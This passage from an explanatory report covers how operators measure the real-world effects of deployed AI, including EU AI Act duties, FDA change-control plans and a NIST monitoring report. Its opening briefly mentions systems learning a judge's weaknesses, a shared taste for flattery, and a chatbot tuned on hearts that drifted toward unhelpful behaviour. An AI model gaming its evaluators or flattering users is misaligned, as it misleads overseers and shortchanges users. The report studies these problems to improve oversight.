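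A held-out judge, a person or model whose scores never enter training, offers some protection because the system can't learn that judge's weaknesses. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar precaution for surrogates. If one arm of an experiment contains unusually active people, its early and late figures will both be high, and the surrogate will look better than it is. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each arm in half and taking the early figure from one half and the late figure from the other. Neither precaution helps with an error that everyone shares, such as a tendency to like flattery. A held-out judge also gradually becomes a target if the team keeps choosing the version that judge prefers.

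Adding measures can reduce the problem, but the remaining errors will be in whatever nobody measures. This is the best argument for letting people block a launch on qualitative evidence, since a tester can notice a fault that no metric covers. OpenAI promised to allow this after its testers' unease about GPT-4o proved justified. But some testers' worries will be mistaken and will delay good updates. To limit the delay, a company could hold the launch for a few days when a tester objects and use that time to design a test for the suspected fault.

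## What do laws and official guidance ask operators to measure after release?

Companies that run holdouts and long experiments mostly do so by choice. The main laws and guidance on AI systems after release call for accuracy figures, reports of serious incidents and, in one narrow case, action against feedback loops. None of the texts discussed here requires an operator to show that its system makes people better off.

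### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". The article doesn't specify how to measure a loop or how to tell whether the mitigation worked.

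Because the rule covers only systems that keep learning, it leaves out many harmful loops.

| Example | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A lender's model updates itself on repayments, which it sees only for loans it approved | Probably |
| Engineers refit the lender's model once a year and release a new version | Unclear |
| A fixed model leads doctors to withhold radiotherapy from patients who would benefit | No, because the model doesn't learn |
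| A fixed sepsis alert prompts an order, and the order raises the next score | No, because the model doesn't learn |
| A general chatbot learns from thumbs-up ratings | Usually not, because the chatbot isn't high-risk |

The yearly refit matters because many organisations retrain this way. If "continue to learn" means only that a model updates itself while in use, a company could avoid the rule by retraining offline, even though the new data contain the same errors. Article 10 of the Act would still offer some protection because it also covers systems that don't keep learning. It requires developers to examine training data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. But examining old data can't show how the next version will affect borrowers or patients.

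The clearest omission is the fixed radiotherapy model. Doctors acted on its predictions and 25 more patients died, even though the model was not learning. Paragraph 4 also requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. This requirement covers fixed models too, but a correct prediction that leads to a bad treatment decision isn't obviously an error in this sense.

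The rest of Article 15 could even favour the wrong model. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the developer measured it. The preventive heart drug described earlier lowered a useful model's AUC, which looks like inconsistent performance, while the radiotherapy model's AUC rose. A regulator could accept a different metric, since the article doesn't prescribe one and requires the Commission to encourage better measurement methods.

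### Performance depends on the stated purpose

*Article 72* in the European Commission's updated text comes closer to requiring outcome measurement. It applies to providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name. They must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those of Article 15. Where relevant, they must also analyse its interaction with other AI systems, which could reveal a hidden feedback loop between two companies' models.

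The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider specifies. If a company sells a sepsis alert "to predict sepsis", it can monitor the AUC and reasonably argue that this measures performance. If it sells the same alert "to reduce deaths from sepsis", it would seem to need data on deaths, and probably a comparison with patients whose doctors didn't see the alert. The company therefore has a reason to choose the narrower purpose.

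The provider may also lack the necessary data. A hospital knows which patients died, but the Act mainly requires organisations using a system to follow the provider's instructions for monitoring it. If those instructions cover only accuracy, perhaps nobody will compare deaths. Article 72 also exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces, which could include the patrol records needed to detect a policing feedback loop.

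Each provider must write a monitoring plan. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans, but lawmakers removed that power in 2026. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, this lets providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. The flexibility is reasonable for a law that covers both medical devices and hiring software, but it leaves providers free to choose measures that make their systems look good.

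### Harm that an incident report can miss

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents under Article 73. The explanation that lawmakers attached to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

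These are outcomes, but reporting works best when someone can connect a particular harm to the AI system. In the radiotherapy example, the patients had end-stage cancer, so a doctor would have little reason to report any one death as an AI incident. The harm appears only when someone compares total deaths under the two policies. Similarly, people a lender wrongly refuses may never learn that a better model would have approved them.

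In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for serious AI incidents. Its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), lists early detection of risks as one of the purposes. The Commission had still not published the final version by mid-2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reviewed the Act's progress.

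### When the EU rules start to apply

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but that July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of them. Article 15 will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said the main reasons were delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

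Sources disagree about when Article 72 applies. The article is in a chapter that the amending law didn't postpone, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since August 2, 2026, for AI in certain regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting and related duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists the rules for high-risk systems under the later dates, but it doesn't discuss Article 72 separately.

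The later dates seem more plausible, because Article 72 covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't yet apply. But the wording leaves room for doubt, so a cautious manufacturer might want to have its monitoring ready now.

A system already on the market when the rules start will generally need to comply only if its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so if a manufacturer sold the first copy of a diagnostic tool in 2027, a private clinic could buy another copy in 2030 that the Act doesn't fully cover. It is less clear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

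### Medical devices in the United States

US law lets the maker of a medical device get approval for some changes in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's 2024 guidance for AI devices recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will carry out and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again each time.

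This lets the FDA examine a retraining loop before it starts, but much depends on the test an update must pass. Suppose a plan allows yearly retraining if the new model has an AUC of at least 0.70 on the previous year's patients. The retrained radiotherapy model would pass with 0.73, and the useful heart model would fail with 0.59. A maker could avoid this by planning to test on a holdout group, which the rules allow but don't require.

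*Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (FDA, 2025) asks companies, hospitals and the public how they measure AI devices in use, with questions on metrics, measurement periods, data sources and what should trigger further evaluation. It notes that many evaluations rely mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how devices will behave as conditions change.

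One question does mention clinical outcomes, but it is about which methods work best for incorporating them and user feedback into model updates. Outcomes would then be used more as material for the next version than as evidence that the current one helps patients. Such updates can also make a working model worse, as in the earlier simulations of retraining.

The request also asks how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance. It doesn't directly ask how the device changes what clinicians do, or whether patients do better as a result. The list of possible causes of drift includes changes in clinical practice but doesn't mention that the device might have caused them.

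The FDA described its request for public comment as neither draft nor final guidance, so it created no new duties. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The agency promised to consider them but gave no date for acting. The law firm Fenwick's analysis, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, describes a longer shift at the FDA, from an early idea of a special approval route for adaptive algorithms to recommendations that cover a device's whole life, including continuous monitoring.

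Device makers already have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. As in Europe, this reporting works better for a visible malfunction than for a small rise in deaths across many patients.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), numbered NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025, where about 200 outside experts took part along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report records the monitoring problems they described and sets no requirements.

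One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The papers contained similar complaints, including a warning that performance figures can be misleading without standard metrics. Another problem is the lack of ground truth, meaning a reliable record of the right answer. Participants also said it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly.

Rao and colleagues sorted monitoring into six categories, including whether a system works as intended, how people interact with it, and its large-scale effects. Human interaction made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected it. The comparison is only suggestive, because neither the participants nor the papers were a random sample. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists "insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops" among the main gaps,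 along with the difficulty of defining metrics for benefits to people.

A model's developer has the best access to it but often knows little about how people use it. The developer may learn what happens only if the organisations that deploy the model share that information, which privacy rules or contracts can prevent. This could make Article 72 hard to comply with, even for a provider that wants to measure outcomes.

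NIST's work is similarly limited in scope. Rao and colleagues concentrated on an AI system and the parts that interact with it directly. They left out measures of society or the wider economy, which kept the task manageable. But an operator who monitors only a recommender and its immediate users might see no problem even if the recommender is gradually making everyone's posts angrier.

### Reward Reports

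Gilbert and colleagues proposed a more direct way to document feedback loops in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A Reward Report describes what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal, and how they expect the system to affect the people and institutions around it. It also covers how they will evaluate the system and when they will review it. The designers update the report as the system changes, so that readers can compare the designers' expectations with what happened.

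For example, a Reward Report for Meta's heart-trained chatbot could state that hearts are a proxy for satisfaction and that the team will watch for a drop in helpfulness. After the first live test, the team could add that the chatbot had begun to say goodbye too often and ask fewer questions. A later team that wanted to triple the weight on hearts would then know to check for these problems.

The format requires designers to state the outcome they care about, which Article 15 doesn't require. But a company can fill in the form without measuring that outcome well or learning much. Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for several systems, including BlenderBot 3, an earlier Meta chatbot. No major operator seems to use the format regularly, and neither the EU rules nor the FDA's require it.

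### Could regulators require outcomes?

Regulators have some good reasons to be cautious about requiring outcome data. A company that sells a medical alert can't control whether a hospital has enough staff to respond. Judging the company by hospitals' death rates would penalise it for serving hospitals with sicker patients. Goodhart's law would also apply to any outcome measure that regulators made a target.

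A duty to record outcomes would be easier to justify than a duty to achieve them. The provider could name the outcome its system is meant to improve. The organisations that use the system could record who received a prediction, what staff did next and what happened to the person. Wisconsin, for example, lacked systematic records of what schools did with its dropout warnings. Such records would make a later comparison possible and would probably cost far less than a trial, but they wouldn't replace a comparison group.
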